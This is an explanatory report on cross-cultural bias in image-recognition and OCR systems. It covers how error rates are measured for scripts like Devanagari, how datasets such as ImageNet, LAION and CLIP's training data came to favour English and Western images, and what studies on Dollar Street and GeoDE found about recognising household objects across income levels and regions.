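# Cross-cultural bias in computer vision: how image-reading systems handle non-Western scripts and objects

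## What image-reading systems do and how their errors are measured

Cross-cultural bias in computer vision means that software that interprets images tends to work less well on the writing, objects and customs of some cultures than on those of others. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) describes a blind person who pointed Microsoft's phone app Seeing AI at one of their T-shirts, which showed an Apsara, a crowned dancer from Khmer (Cambodian) tradition. The app described an animal, but the person knew that none of their shirts had one.

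Image-reading systems have two main jobs, naming what a picture shows and turning text in a picture into text a computer can use. Until recently these were separate technologies, and many products still treat them as separate.

### The kinds of system

An object classifier takes a photo, scores every label on a fixed list, and returns the few labels with the highest scores. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested commercial cloud services that return labels this way. TapTapSee, an object-recognition app popular with blind people, does the same. A classifier can't return a name that isn't on its list. If the list has "dress" and "robe" but no word for a particular garment, the best it can do is return the label for a similar one.

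Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of text into characters that a computer can store, search or read aloud. *RoundTripOCR* (2024) describes a traditional OCR program as one that cleans up the image, splits the text into characters and identifies them. What a program can read depends mainly on the script, or writing system. One script can serve many languages. Devanagari is used for Hindi and Marathi, and Latin for English, Turkish and Vietnamese.

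A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so the same model can name an object, describe a room or transcribe a page, depending on the request. Be My AI, a feature of the assistance app Be My Eyes, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe users' photos and answer follow-up questions. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) compared OCR across 158 scripts. All fourteen systems it tested were vision-language models, instructed to transcribe the text in the image without commentary. Such models are not restricted to a fixed list of labels, but this freedom also lets them produce fluent sentences that have little to do with the picture.

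All these systems learn from training data, a large collection of images paired with correct answers. For a classifier the answer is a label, and for OCR it is a transcription. During training, a program adjusts the system's internal numbers in small steps until its outputs come close to the answers. The system learns what soap looks like only from these images, so it will probably misidentify a kind of soap that rarely appears in them.

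Contrastive training uses captions as the answers. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training adjusts both encoders on batches of captioned images so that each image's numbers lie close to those of its own caption and far from those of the others. To label a new photo, a user supplies candidate phrases and picks the one whose numbers lie closest to the photo's. Users are therefore not limited to a fixed list of labels, but the model can still only connect a thing with a word if the training captions did so often enough. Many vision-language models use the image encoder from a contrastive model to read images, so a gap in the captions can carry over into them.

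### What bias means here

"Bias" has several meanings in this field. Here it means a difference in quality of service, intended or not, where the same product works better for some groups of users than for others. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) lists the harms to people who get the worse service: alienation, the extra labour of getting the system to work, and the loss of its intended benefits.

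It is less clear whether every performance gap counts as bias. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on language models, calls for performance that is "equal, or justifiably different, across groups", and people can disagree about what is justified. For example, an app's failure to read Khmer is arguably easier to justify if its maker announces the limitation than if the app returns nonsense without warning.

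Researchers rarely measure directly how well these systems serve users. DeVries and colleagues point out that the input to an image classifier includes no information about who the user is or what group they belong to. Their study groups photos by the homes they came from, so its accuracy figures describe photos rather than people. Drawing conclusions about people from these figures is reasonable because most people photograph their own surroundings, but the inference can fail, as with the Apsara shirt, which belonged to somebody living in the United States.

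Stereotyped image generation is a separate problem, in which a program draws new pictures and the concern is how they affect viewers' beliefs about a group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) discusses harms of this sort; one of its examples is a search engine that returned more men than women for the word "doctor". The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because a failure of service can demean people too. Alharbi and colleagues considered the animal label on the Apsara offensive as well as wrong.

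Errors in face analysis are more closely related to cross-cultural bias. DeVries and colleagues cite studies in which commercial gender classifiers made substantially more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, which is a difference in quality of service by any definition. These errors fall outside cross-cultural bias as this report uses the term, which covers errors on what people write, make, eat, wear and keep at home rather than on their bodies.

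It also differs from what researchers call allocative harm, the unfair distribution of jobs, money or other opportunities. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) notes that one can lead to the other, and gives the example of software that processes job application videos. A poor reading matters much more once somebody bases a decision on it.

"Western" and "non-Western" mean different things in different studies. DeVries and colleagues group photos by country and household income. Their photos come from 264 homes in 54 countries, each with an estimate of the family's monthly consumption in dollars, adjusted for local prices. Kargaran and colleagues instead group scripts by how much of the web uses them. Latin is the only script in the top tier, nine scripts including Arabic, Greek and Chinese characters are in the middle, and the other 148 are at the bottom. Alharbi and colleagues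 interviewed people only in the United States, some of whom wanted to read Korean, Khmer or Arabic.

These groupings do not coincide. Burkina Faso and Somalia are poor and outside the West, but French and Somali, which people write there, use Latin letters. Greece is usually considered Western, but its script is in the same tier as Arabic. Japan is rich and non-Western. Language also matters within a script. Kargaran and colleagues observe that models often confuse the Icelandic letter þ with p, and suggest that training mostly on English is part of the reason. Results on scripts are therefore poor evidence of how well a system recognizes objects in a kitchen, and results on poor households are limited evidence of how well it handles rich ones in Seoul or Riyadh.

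### Measuring errors in text

The standard measure for OCR is the character error rate (CER). A program compares the system's transcription with the correct text and finds the smallest number of single-character changes that separates them. It counts wrong characters (S, for substitutions), missing ones (D, for deletions) and added ones (I, for insertions), and divides the total by N, the length of the correct text:

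CER = (S + D + I) / N

A character error rate (CER) of zero means a perfect transcription. The rate can exceed 100% because added characters count as errors, so a few very bad transcriptions can distort an average. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) reports that the model DeepSeek-OCR had a median CER of 1.5% on blurred images but a mean of 73.7%. The mean was so high because the model fell into a loop and repeated text on 2% of the samples. Error rates on those samples must have averaged thousands of percent to raise the mean that far.

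Kargaran and colleagues avoid this by capping CER at 100%, so looping on 2% of samples can add at most two points to the mean. They also ignore spaces and score four versions of each output (unchanged, reversed, in lower case, and without combining marks such as accents), keeping the best result. These choices tend to lower their reported error rates.

CER depends on what counts as a character. It normally counts code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to letters and marks. The word हिन्दी ("Hindi" in Devanagari) has six: the letter *ha*, the vowel sign *i*, the letter *na*, a joining mark called the virama, the letter *da* and the vowel sign *ī*. The virama fuses *na* and *da* into a single shape. If an OCR system misses the virama and returns हिनदी, it has made one deletion in six code points, a CER of about 17%.

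A reader of Hindi sees fewer than six characters in हिन्दी, though. The W3C, which sets standards for the web, divides the word into two units, हि and न्दी. Unicode has its own rule for grouping code points into what users perceive as characters. When Cowan (2014) discussed न्दी on a W3C mailing list, the rule split it into two groups, making three for the whole word. The current rule (Unicode Consortium, 2026) keeps Devanagari consonants together when a virama joins them, which gives the same two units as the W3C. If a system omits the virama, न्दी becomes न and दी, which count as one wrong group and one extra group under the current rule.

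| Unit of counting | Correct word | OCR output | Errors | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code points | 6 code points | 5 code points | 1 missing | 17% |
| Letter groups, older Unicode rule | हि · न् · दी | हि · न · दी | 1 wrong | 33% |
| Letter groups, current Unicode rule | हि · न्दी | हि · न · दी | 1 wrong, 1 extra | 100% |

A single short word exaggerates how much the choice of unit affects the error rate. Nisfer, Kavindya and colleagues (2026), in *grapheme-kit*, ran Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR program, on computer-rendered sentences in twelve languages and scored the results by code point and by letter group. For Hindi, the character error rate (CER) was 0.70% by code point and 0.71% by letter group, and for Dutch and French the two rates were the same. They also deliberately damaged correct sentences. When they deleted one code point, the average CER was higher by letter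 group (1.42%) than by code point (0.82%). When they deleted a whole letter group, it was lower by letter group (1.12%) than by code point (1.42%).

Their Tamil error rate fell much further, from 5.48% to 0.62%, but the change of unit can hardly explain this. Tamil has about 1.6 code points per letter group, so each wrong group would have to contain about fourteen code-point errors for grouping alone to lower the rate that much. A more likely cause is that the software of Nisfer and colleagues standardizes inconsistent encodings before it counts errors. If so, most of the apparent Tamil errors were letters that looked right on the page but were stored differently. Small differences in CER between scripts are somewhat suspect for this reason, though a gap between 2% and 80% is not.

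An average error rate also doesn't measure how many sentences came out usable, so Kargaran and colleagues report the near-perfect rate (Acc@5), the share of sentences with a CER of 5% or less. A 60-character sentence passes with up to three errors. Below 20 characters, a single error is enough to fail, so हिनदी fails whichever unit one counts in. Most of the test sentences have 30 to 100 characters, but for scripts with very little text available the researchers used single words, for which the same threshold is stricter.

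The two measures can rank systems differently. A system that makes four errors in every 60-character sentence has a CER of 6.7% and an Acc@5 of zero. A system that transcribes nine sentences perfectly and gets every character of the tenth wrong has a worse CER of 10%, but an Acc@5 of 90%. The second system is more useful for most purposes, provided somebody can tell which sentence is wrong.

Both measures weight all errors equally. In a test on 100 clean Devanagari samples, *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* counts 197 errors for EasyOCR, a traditional program, and 203 for the vision-language model Qwen 2.5-VL. The totals are close, but EasyOCR got 69 numerals and only 3 fused consonants wrong, while Qwen got 3 numerals and 37 fused consonants wrong. Qwen would therefore be better for checking the amount on a bill, though EasyOCR might well be better for finding a surname.

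### Measuring errors in naming objects

A common measure for object classifiers is top-five accuracy, the share of images for which one of the system's five best guesses is right. DeVries and colleagues write it "accuracy@5", which is easy to confuse with Acc@5, where the five is a percentage of wrong characters, not a number of guesses.

Top-five accuracy is lenient because only one of a system's five labels has to be right. For one of the photos, which shows soap in a British home, IBM's Watson service returned "gas tank", "storage tank", "toiletry", "dispenser" and "soap dispenser", in that order. An annotator could reasonably mark that list correct because of its last label, but a blind user who heard only the first would think the photo showed a gas tank.

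Measured error also depends on who judges the answers. DeVries and colleagues showed each photo and its correct label to human annotators, all in the United States, and asked whether any of the five guesses matched. The researchers looked for a resulting bias and judged it to be very small, which is plausible for soap and toothbrushes. Assuming the same for ritual objects or regional dishes would be riskier, because an outsider may not know that two names refer to different things.

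Neither measure works for the free-form descriptions that vision-language models produce, since there is no single correct text to compare them with and no ranked list of guesses. Researchers can ask the model questions with known answers, which makes scoring easy but covers only what they thought to ask. They can also ask users what went wrong, as Alharbi and colleagues did in interviews with 26 people who were blind or had low vision. Those interviews revealed the Apsara error, but interviews can't show how often such errors happen.

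## How image training data came to be mostly Western and labelled in English

Most image datasets of the 2010s began as a list of English words. The best known is ImageNet, first released in 2009. Its builders wanted hand-checked photos for most English nouns. Researchers have trained many classifiers on it and still use it to test models trained on other data. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how the builders chose the words, searched for photos and recruited people to check them.

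### From nouns to photos

ImageNet took its category names from WordNet, an English database that groups synonyms into sets, one for each concept. Each ImageNet category corresponds to one of these sets. The version used in the yearly ImageNet competition has 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million training photos. The organizers first drew 1,000 categories at random and removed any they considered too obscure. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, which now make up 120 of the 1,000.

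Under this scheme, an object without an English name can't have a category. DeVries and colleagues suggest that this affects some clothing styles, cultural events and household items. The *yalı*, a traditional Turkish waterside house, is a likely case. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) gives it as an example of a concept missing from the English captions that filters rate highest.

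An English word can also cover things that look quite different. DeVries and colleagues note that an Indian wedding looks little like an American one, and that "spices" in Indonesia differ from what an English shopper would picture. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for English nouns and their Hindi translations and got visibly different results. They showed sample images but did not measure the difference, so the comparison illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

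ImageNet's builders searched for each set of synonyms on several image search engines. To find more photos, they also translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Because the queries started from English categories, translating them could bring in Chinese photos but not categories that exist only in Chinese.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked the photos. They were shown a definition and a batch of candidates, and marked the ones that contained the object. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that the workers could only confirm or reject the proposed label, and saw no alternatives. A later check found 99.7% of the labels correct, but that figure covers only photos that the search engines had returned and the workers had accepted, so it doesn't measure what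 was missing.

Mechanical Turk had workers around the world, and where annotators live seems to make little difference to how they label household goods. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) used photos from Dollar Street, the collection of household photos that DeVries and colleagues had used. They selected photos whose labels an annotator had disputed and showed them to people in several countries. Annotators from the photo's own region rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and annotators from elsewhere rejected it 46.8% of the time.

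### Where the photos came from

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) tried to trace photos in two datasets to their countries of origin. They succeeded for about 2 million of the 9 million photos in Open Images, a dataset from 2016, and for a smaller share of those in ImageNet.

Among the Open Images photos with a known location, 32% came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe. In ImageNet, the American share was about 45%. China supplied about 1% of the located photos in each dataset and India about 2%, though together they had more than a third of the world's population. The photos without a known location may have a different mix, but it would have to be very different to bring those two countries near their share of the population.

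DeVries and colleagues later mapped the Flickr photos in both datasets and in COCO, a widely used collection of captioned scenes, using the locations Flickr stores with them. All three maps had few photos from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia.

Shankar and colleagues also tested how such a mix affects a classifier. They asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web photos that matched certain labels and came from a community they identified with. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled the bridegrooms in these photos as chain mail, and sometimes as cloth, an academic gown or a vestment. A second classifier, trained on Open Images, consistently gave the correct label a high probability for American bridegrooms, but its probabilities for Ethiopian and Pakistani bridegrooms varied widely. The Hyderabad participants used ordinary web search, which relies partly on image classifiers,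 so the test may have missed the photos that are hardest to recognize.

### From categories to captions

Contrastive models such as CLIP learn from captions and don't need a list of categories, but OpenAI used a list of search terms to collect CLIP's training data. Each of the 400 million training pairs had a caption containing at least one of 500,000 terms. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* lists the sources of these terms as words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, common word pairs, the titles of frequently searched articles, and any WordNet concepts not yet covered. The terms were mostly English, so a photo captioned entirely in Thai would match almost none of them.

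OpenAI's researchers also looked at an existing collection of 100 million Flickr photos. They kept only those with a title or description in natural English, which left 15 million. Many of the rejected photos had only a camera's file name for a title, so it isn't clear how many were excluded because of their language.

Public datasets soon followed. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes the largest of its time, which took images and their alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Alt-text is the description that a web page stores for an image, which screen readers read aloud to blind users. Software sorted the descriptions into English, other languages and unidentified, and discarded any shorter than five characters. This rule would discard 富士山, the Japanese name of Mount Fuji, because it has only three characters, but keep "Mount Fuji".

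The finished dataset has 2.32 billion pairs in English, 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages and 1.27 billion in no identifiable language. English makes up about 40% of the total, or just over half of the pairs whose language is known. The most common other languages are Russian, French, German, Spanish and Chinese. But developers have often used only the English part. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, describe this as the common way of using LAION's data, and list CLIP and two of its best-known successors, ALIGN and SigLIP, among the models trained only on English captions.

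### Filtering by match score

Much alt-text has little to do with its image, so dataset builders discard pairs that don't seem to match, usually with an existing contrastive model. The model converts the image and the caption into two lists of numbers, and the match score is the cosine similarity of those lists. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. LAION's builders kept English pairs with a score of at least 0.28 and other pairs with a score of at least 0.26, which removed about 90% of 50 billion images.

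CLIP, the model that scores how well each caption matches its image, learned from English captions, so an accurate caption in Thai may score no better than a wrong one in English. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, measured the effect on 12.8 million image-caption pairs from the raw pool of DataComp, a project for comparing ways to build such datasets. They used CLIP to keep the best-scoring 30%, as DataComp's developers had done. In a sample of 100,000 pairs, 35.5% of the captions were in English, and 48% of those English captions passed the filter.

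These figures imply that only about 20% of non-English captions passed, and that English rose from 35.5% of the pool to about 57% of what was left. Western European languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the next-highest pass rates. Pairs from non-Western web domains and from websites hosted in non-Western countries also tended to fail more often.

Language accounts for much of this difference but probably not all of it. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English text, some gaps between Western and non-Western countries remained, but they were smaller. They don't claim that a photo's origin causes it to fail, because websites in some countries may write better alt-text. They expect similar results for LAION-5B. The effect there may be weaker, because LAION's builders scored non-English captions with a multilingual version of CLIP.

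ImageNet also influences datasets that contain none of its photos, because developers choose match-score filters and cut-offs partly by training a model on the remaining data and testing it on ImageNet. A filter that favours English captions does well on this test, since many of ImageNet's photos are American and its labels are in English. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the filter, even if nobody meant to exclude other languages.

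### What current datasets contain

*Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent detailed count of the places named in image captions. It covers the English part of Re-LAION (a cleaned version of LAION-5B), DataComp's main dataset, and Google's Conceptual 12M. The researchers looked at captions for 20 common things, such as houses, roads, kitchens and flags. They used a language model to find place names in the captions and match them to countries, and trained a classifier to discard images that didn't show the thing named. The United States, Britain and Canada together accounted for 48.0% of the captions with a known place, all of Africa for 3.8%, and South America for 1.8%.

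In Re-LAION, a country's share of the data correlated much more closely with its gross domestic product (0.84) than with its population (0.26). This suggests that the English-language web is skewed towards rich countries even before anyone filters it.

These shares vary greatly with the language of the captions. In Re-LAION's Spanish captions, 26.4% of the known places were in South America, and in the Japanese captions, Japan had the largest share. A developer who discards the Spanish captions therefore also discards many of the pictures of South America.

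More than half of the English captions named no place. The share was 83% for kitchen captions in Re-LAION but only 20% for flag captions. The count is therefore least reliable for ordinary interiors, where differences between homes most affect a classifier. An American shop selling kitchens has little reason to mention the country, so the true American share could be higher than measured.

All of these audits depend on open data. OpenAI described how it chose CLIP's search terms, but Hong and colleagues note that it neither released the image-text pairs nor fully described how it filtered them. Google released Conceptual 12M but has not disclosed how its crawlers collected the images. Basu and colleagues expect closed datasets to resemble the open ones to some extent, because developers build them in similar ways. They could not check this, so the open datasets are at best a rough guide to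 what the newest commercial models were trained on.

### Whether the data cause the gap

The evidence so far shows only that skewed data and uneven accuracy occur together. *Babel-ImageNet* (2023) translates ImageNet's labels into 92 languages and plots the accuracy of models trained on LAION-5B against the number of captions in each language. The plot can't show that a lack of captions causes low accuracy, because languages with few captions may also be harder for a model in other ways. A better test is to train the same model on different data and compare the results.

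Pouget and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SigLIP, a contrastive model that works on the same principle as CLIP, on three datasets drawn from WebLI, a Google collection of captioned web images. The first contained only images with English captions. The second contained images from the whole web with captions in their original languages, and the third contained the same images with every caption machine-translated into English. The researchers trained three models per dataset to allow for chance, each on 10 billion image-caption pairs with the same computing power.

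The table shows how often the model's first choice was correct.

| Test | English captions only | Global, original captions | Global, translated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Common objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Concepts chosen by native speakers of five languages (MaRVL) | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries (GLDv2) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
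| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

All five differences between the English-only and translated versions were statistically significant, but only the one for landmarks was large. The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for Toronto's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal. Training on the global data with its original captions made almost no difference on Dollar Street. The test labels are in English, which disadvantages a model whose training was split among many languages.

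With the English-only data, accuracy on Dollar Street was 29.9% for homes with a monthly income under $200 and 62.4% for those in the highest income group. Removing the English-only filter and using translated global data narrowed this gap from 32.5 points to 27.4, or by about a sixth. Accuracy rose for Africa and South America but fell for North America and Europe. On MaRVL, accuracy improved for the Indonesian, Turkish and Chinese concepts but hardly changed for the Tamil and Swahili ones, perhaps because the unfiltered web has little Tamil or Swahili material.

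Two further results support a causal reading. Pouget and colleagues trained other models on mixtures of the English-only and translated global data. As the global share rose from one-sixth to five-sixths, accuracy on landmarks rose from 46.4% to 49.7%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.3% to 68.9%. They also tested the image encoders alone, without English captions or labels, and found that the English-only encoder had evidently learned less about how places differ. Given up to 25 example photos from each country in GeoDE, a simple classifier using that encoder's output identified the right country for 23% of new photos, compared with 37% for the encoder trained on global data.

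Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 128 million image-caption pairs from DataComp's raw pool, but separated the effect of the pictures from that of the captions. They translated every caption into English, recomputed the match scores and kept the highest-scoring pairs. Most of the selected captions were translations, whereas English captions had dominated the selection made without translation. With the same amount of training, accuracy on GeoDE rose by 4.2% on average and by 5.5% for photos from Africa.

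To test whether translation alone explained the improvement, the researchers kept the originally selected images and translated only their captions. Accuracy in GeoDE's worst-scoring region fell from 68.8% to 66.8%, while selecting again after translation raised it to 70.9%. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from pictures that the original filter had thrown away. Those pictures differ from the ones with English captions, since a simple classifier could tell the two groups apart 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

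It is less obvious why African photos gained the most, since African languages made up only a small part of the new training set and Europe had the second-largest gain. More varied pictures may help a model recognize unfamiliar versions of an object, wherever the pictures come from.

Pouget and colleagues found that global data lowered accuracy on ImageNet, while Nguyen and colleagues found an increase from 31.6% to 32.9%. The size of the datasets may explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues had a small pool with too few good English image-text pairs, so translated pairs added something new. Pouget and colleagues, at Google, had far more English data.

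Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, found that results on common Western-centred tests level off at 100 billion training pairs, while results on tests of cultural diversity keep improving. A developer who looks only at the Western tests could conclude too early that more web data no longer helps. Wang and colleagues also found that filtering with models such as CLIP may reduce the cultural diversity of the data.

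However, most of the accuracy gap between richer and poorer households on Dollar Street remained after Pouget and colleagues removed the language filter. Part of the reason may be that the unfiltered web also has few pictures of poor households. Gustafson and colleagues looked for other causes and found that accuracy had almost no correlation with image resolution and only a weak one with the number of training photos in a category. The weak link to photo numbers is little evidence against the data explanation, because a dataset can have thousands of photos of stoves and still lack the kinds that poorer households use.

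Annotators also described how each photo differed from typical photos of the same object. In photos from low-income homes, CLIP's errors were most strongly associated with unusual texture, partly hidden objects, and dark lighting. Annotators noted unusual texture in 10.2% of photos from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes. A half-hidden object in a dark photo is hard to recognize whatever the training data, so even a perfectly representative dataset would probably leave some gap.

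The training method also affects accuracy. Gustafson and colleagues compared two versions of the same classifier, both trained on ImageNet, one using a method that reduces reliance on texture. On the low-income photos with unusual texture, top-five accuracy was 25.2% for the standard version and 29.3% for the one trained to rely less on texture.

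## Recognising household objects in different countries

Most of what researchers know about how recognition of household objects varies around the world comes from Dollar Street, a project that photographed the belongings of families at very different income levels. DeVries and colleagues at Facebook used its photos to test six image-recognition systems. They removed abstract categories such as "most loved item", which left 20,455 photos in 117 categories, such as soap, stoves, toothbrushes and front doors. The systems were the February 2019 versions of five cloud services (Microsoft Azure, Clarifai, Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and IBM Watson) and one classifier trained only on public data.

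Top-five accuracy, averaged over the six systems, was about 10 points lower for homes with monthly incomes under $50 than for those with incomes over $3,500. It was 15 to 20 points lower for photos from Somalia and Burkina Faso than for photos from the United States. The income pattern was the same for every system, and a private Facebook system gave similar results by country, so one company's choices are unlikely to be the cause. One limitation is that the annotators who judged the answers were all American.

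One photo shows soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month. All six systems labelled it as food. Azure's five labels were "food", "cheese", "bread", "cake" and "sandwich", and Watson's included "turmeric". Four of the five cloud services also failed to identify the soap in the British photo, but they returned related labels such as "sink", "faucet" or "bathroom accessory". Somebody who hears "bathroom accessory" could still guess that the object is soap, which they could not do from "sandwich".

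Later studies found larger gaps. When Gustafson and colleagues had CLIP choose among Dollar Street's own categories, its top-five accuracy was 25.7 points lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones. Scores on Dollar Street are only comparable within a study, so the larger gap doesn't mean that recognition got worse after 2019. The two studies divided incomes differently, and DeVries and colleagues had people judge the answers, whereas Gustafson and colleagues had a program match them to the labels.

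### Appearance and setting

Based on examples they looked at, DeVries and colleagues suggested two reasons why a system might fail on a familiar kind of object. The object may look different, as dish soap does from country to country, or it may be in an unexpected place, like a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom.

Gustafson and colleagues tested the idea on about 14,000 of the photos. They chose three reference photos for each category and asked ten annotators in South-East Asia to mark how every other photo differed from them. The annotators had a list of sixteen features, including colour, shape, pose, background and texture, and picked about three per photo. The researchers then calculated an error ratio for each feature:

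error ratio = (share of errors with the feature − share of photos with the feature) / share of photos with the feature

A ratio of 0 means the feature is as common among the errors as among all the photos, and a ratio of 1 means it is twice as common. For CLIP's errors in low-income homes, texture had the highest ratio, 1.7. In high-income homes, the errors mostly involved objects that were small in the picture.

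Background, the feature closest to what DeVries and colleagues meant by setting, was less strongly linked to errors in low-income homes than texture, hidden parts or dark lighting. It did matter for a few categories, such as African photos of bathrooms and showers, where an unusual background was about twice as common among CLIP's errors as elsewhere. For African sofas, the problem was texture, with a ratio of 7.2. Appearance therefore seems to explain more of the errors than setting does, except where the object is a room or part of one.

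Roofs, ceilings, nappies, radios and floors differed most between poor and rich homes, while pens, phones and vegetable plots hardly differed. The drop in accuracy was about three times as large for the quarter of categories that varied most with income as for the quarter that varied least. This fits the appearance explanation well. If the photos from poor homes were just low quality, accuracy should have dropped about as much for pens as for roofs.

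The method is partly circular, though. The reference photos were mostly those that an ImageNet-trained classifier had recognized with the most confidence, so the annotators were partly marking how much each photo differed from those a classifier could already recognize easily. Texture may also be more a symptom of the problem than its cause. As the previous section described, training a classifier to rely less on texture helped with low-income photos that had unusual texture. But Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, found that the same kind of training slightly widened the overall gap between European and African photos on Dollar Street, from 15.2 to 16.2 points.

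### Labels that describe a use

Some answers counted as errors are correct. DeVries and colleagues noticed that Dollar Street sometimes labels an object by its purpose, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home may be a set of pots that keep food cool. A system that answers "pot" identifies the object correctly but is marked wrong. Poor homes probably have more of these substitutes, in which case the labels exaggerate the gap in accuracy between richer and poorer homes.

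Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, tried to measure how often Dollar Street's labels don't match the objects shown. They used a later, larger version of the dataset, with 38,479 photos from 63 countries. One AI model described each photo, a second picked out the object that served the stated purpose, and a third compared that object's name with the original label. On average, 38% of the labels didn't match. One photo labelled "toothpaste", from a Malawian home with an income of $84 a month, shows charcoal, which some people use to clean their teeth. For most purposes, "charcoal" would be the better label.

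The 38% may be too high, because a language model made the final comparison and could have counted harmless differences in wording. Gustafson and colleagues' annotators disputed only 18% of the labels they saw, and the disputes were concentrated in certain categories. In a second round covering only the disputed photos, annotators rejected the label 88% of the time for toilet paper and 84% of the time for refrigerators, but only 10% of the time for medication.

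Nwatu and colleagues then checked whether the wording of the labels affects the gap between richer and poorer homes. For each of 270 categories, they had CLIP pick the best-matching photos from the whole collection, first by name ("bed") and then by use ("object that provides a place to sleep"). Searching by use reduced the gap by a median of 6 points. With SigLIP 2, a newer contrastive model from Google, the reduction was 11 points.

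CLIP found fewer correct photos overall when the prompt described an object's use instead of naming it. Given a description of something that cleans dishes, it often returned photos of dishes. The gap between richer and poorer homes may therefore have narrowed partly because results for richer homes got worse. Prompts that gave both the name and the use worked better. They clearly improved results for poorer homes and only slightly worsened those for richer ones, so at least some of the original gap came from the names and not from the model's ability to recognise the objects.

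### Poverty, photo quality and place

One objection to calling this cultural bias is that Dollar Street may mostly measure poverty. A bare, dark room is hard to photograph in any country, and poor families own older and more improvised things whatever their culture.

The Dollar Street dataset can't fully separate the effects of income and region on recognition, because the two overlap too much. Gustafson and colleagues found that 55% of its African photos came from low-income homes, while none of its European photos did. The dataset therefore can't show how well a system would recognise the belongings of a poor family in Romania, for example.

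DeVries and colleagues compared object-recognition accuracy across income levels within India, the country with the most photos (2,221), and found that accuracy still rose with income. Poverty therefore affects accuracy independently of country, and researchers who compare only countries will attribute some of the effect of poverty to geography.

The best evidence that place matters too comes from *GeoDE*, a collection of 61,940 photos spread roughly evenly over six world regions and 40 kinds of object. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people in those regions to take new photos in good light, with the object in focus, unobstructed and filling at least a quarter of the picture. Staff checked every photo by hand. These rules exclude most of the dark and half-hidden objects that caused problems in Dollar Street.

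The researchers tested an early version of CLIP and a classifier trained on the matching ImageNet categories. The table shows how often each model's top prediction was correct.

| Region | Main countries | CLIP | ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Italy, Romania, Spain, United Kingdom | 85.8% | 69.9% |
| Americas | Argentina, Colombia, Mexico | 84.4% | 68.6% |
| West Asia | Saudi Arabia, Turkey, United Arab Emirates | 84.0% | 69.4% |
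| South-East Asia | Indonesia, Philippines, Thailand | 81.9% | 67.3% |
| East Asia | China, Japan, South Korea | 79.9% | 63.3% |
| Africa | Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa | 78.7% | 62.7% |

Poverty does not easily explain why both systems did worse on photos from East Asia than on those from Latin America or South-East Asia, since Japan and South Korea are much richer than Colombia or Indonesia. CLIP recognized 95% of the stoves in the Americas and 67% of those in East Asia. It recognized over 88% of European fences, but about 60% of those in Africa and South-East Asia. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy varied more between regions than chance would explain, and for 21 of them the variation remained statistically significant under a much stricter test.

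Not every low score on GeoDE reflects a cultural difference. CLIP's worst category was "dustbin", at 37%, but GeoDE also has a category for "waste container", and the two are easy to confuse in any country.

The regional gap on GeoDE is much smaller than on Dollar Street. Richards and colleagues ran the same models on both datasets and compared Europe with Africa. For the best CLIP model, the gap was 17.0 points on Dollar Street and 6.5 on GeoDE. Poverty and bad photos probably account for a good part of the difference between the two gaps.

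But GeoDE is also an easier test in ways that hide cultural differences. Its participants needed a phone and an app, so it probably includes few of the poorest households. Its categories are things that people have almost everywhere. Nwatu and colleagues listed 100 less common objects, such as the calabash and the earthen pot, and found none of them among GeoDE's 40 categories. When too few photos of stoves came in, Ramaswamy and colleagues defined "stove" for participants as an electric, gas or induction cooking surface, which excludes charcoal stoves like those in Dollar Street. GeoDE is good evidence that a regional gap exists apart from poverty, but it probably underestimates the size of that gap.

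### Whether better models close the gap

Improvements on ImageNet have only partly carried over to Dollar Street. Richards and colleagues compared accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on other tests for 98 models, from ordinary ImageNet classifiers to CLIP models trained on two billion captioned images. For every point gained on ImageNet, models gained only about half a point on Dollar Street, compared with about 1.4 points on tests that show ImageNet's objects as sketches, as artworks or in odd poses.

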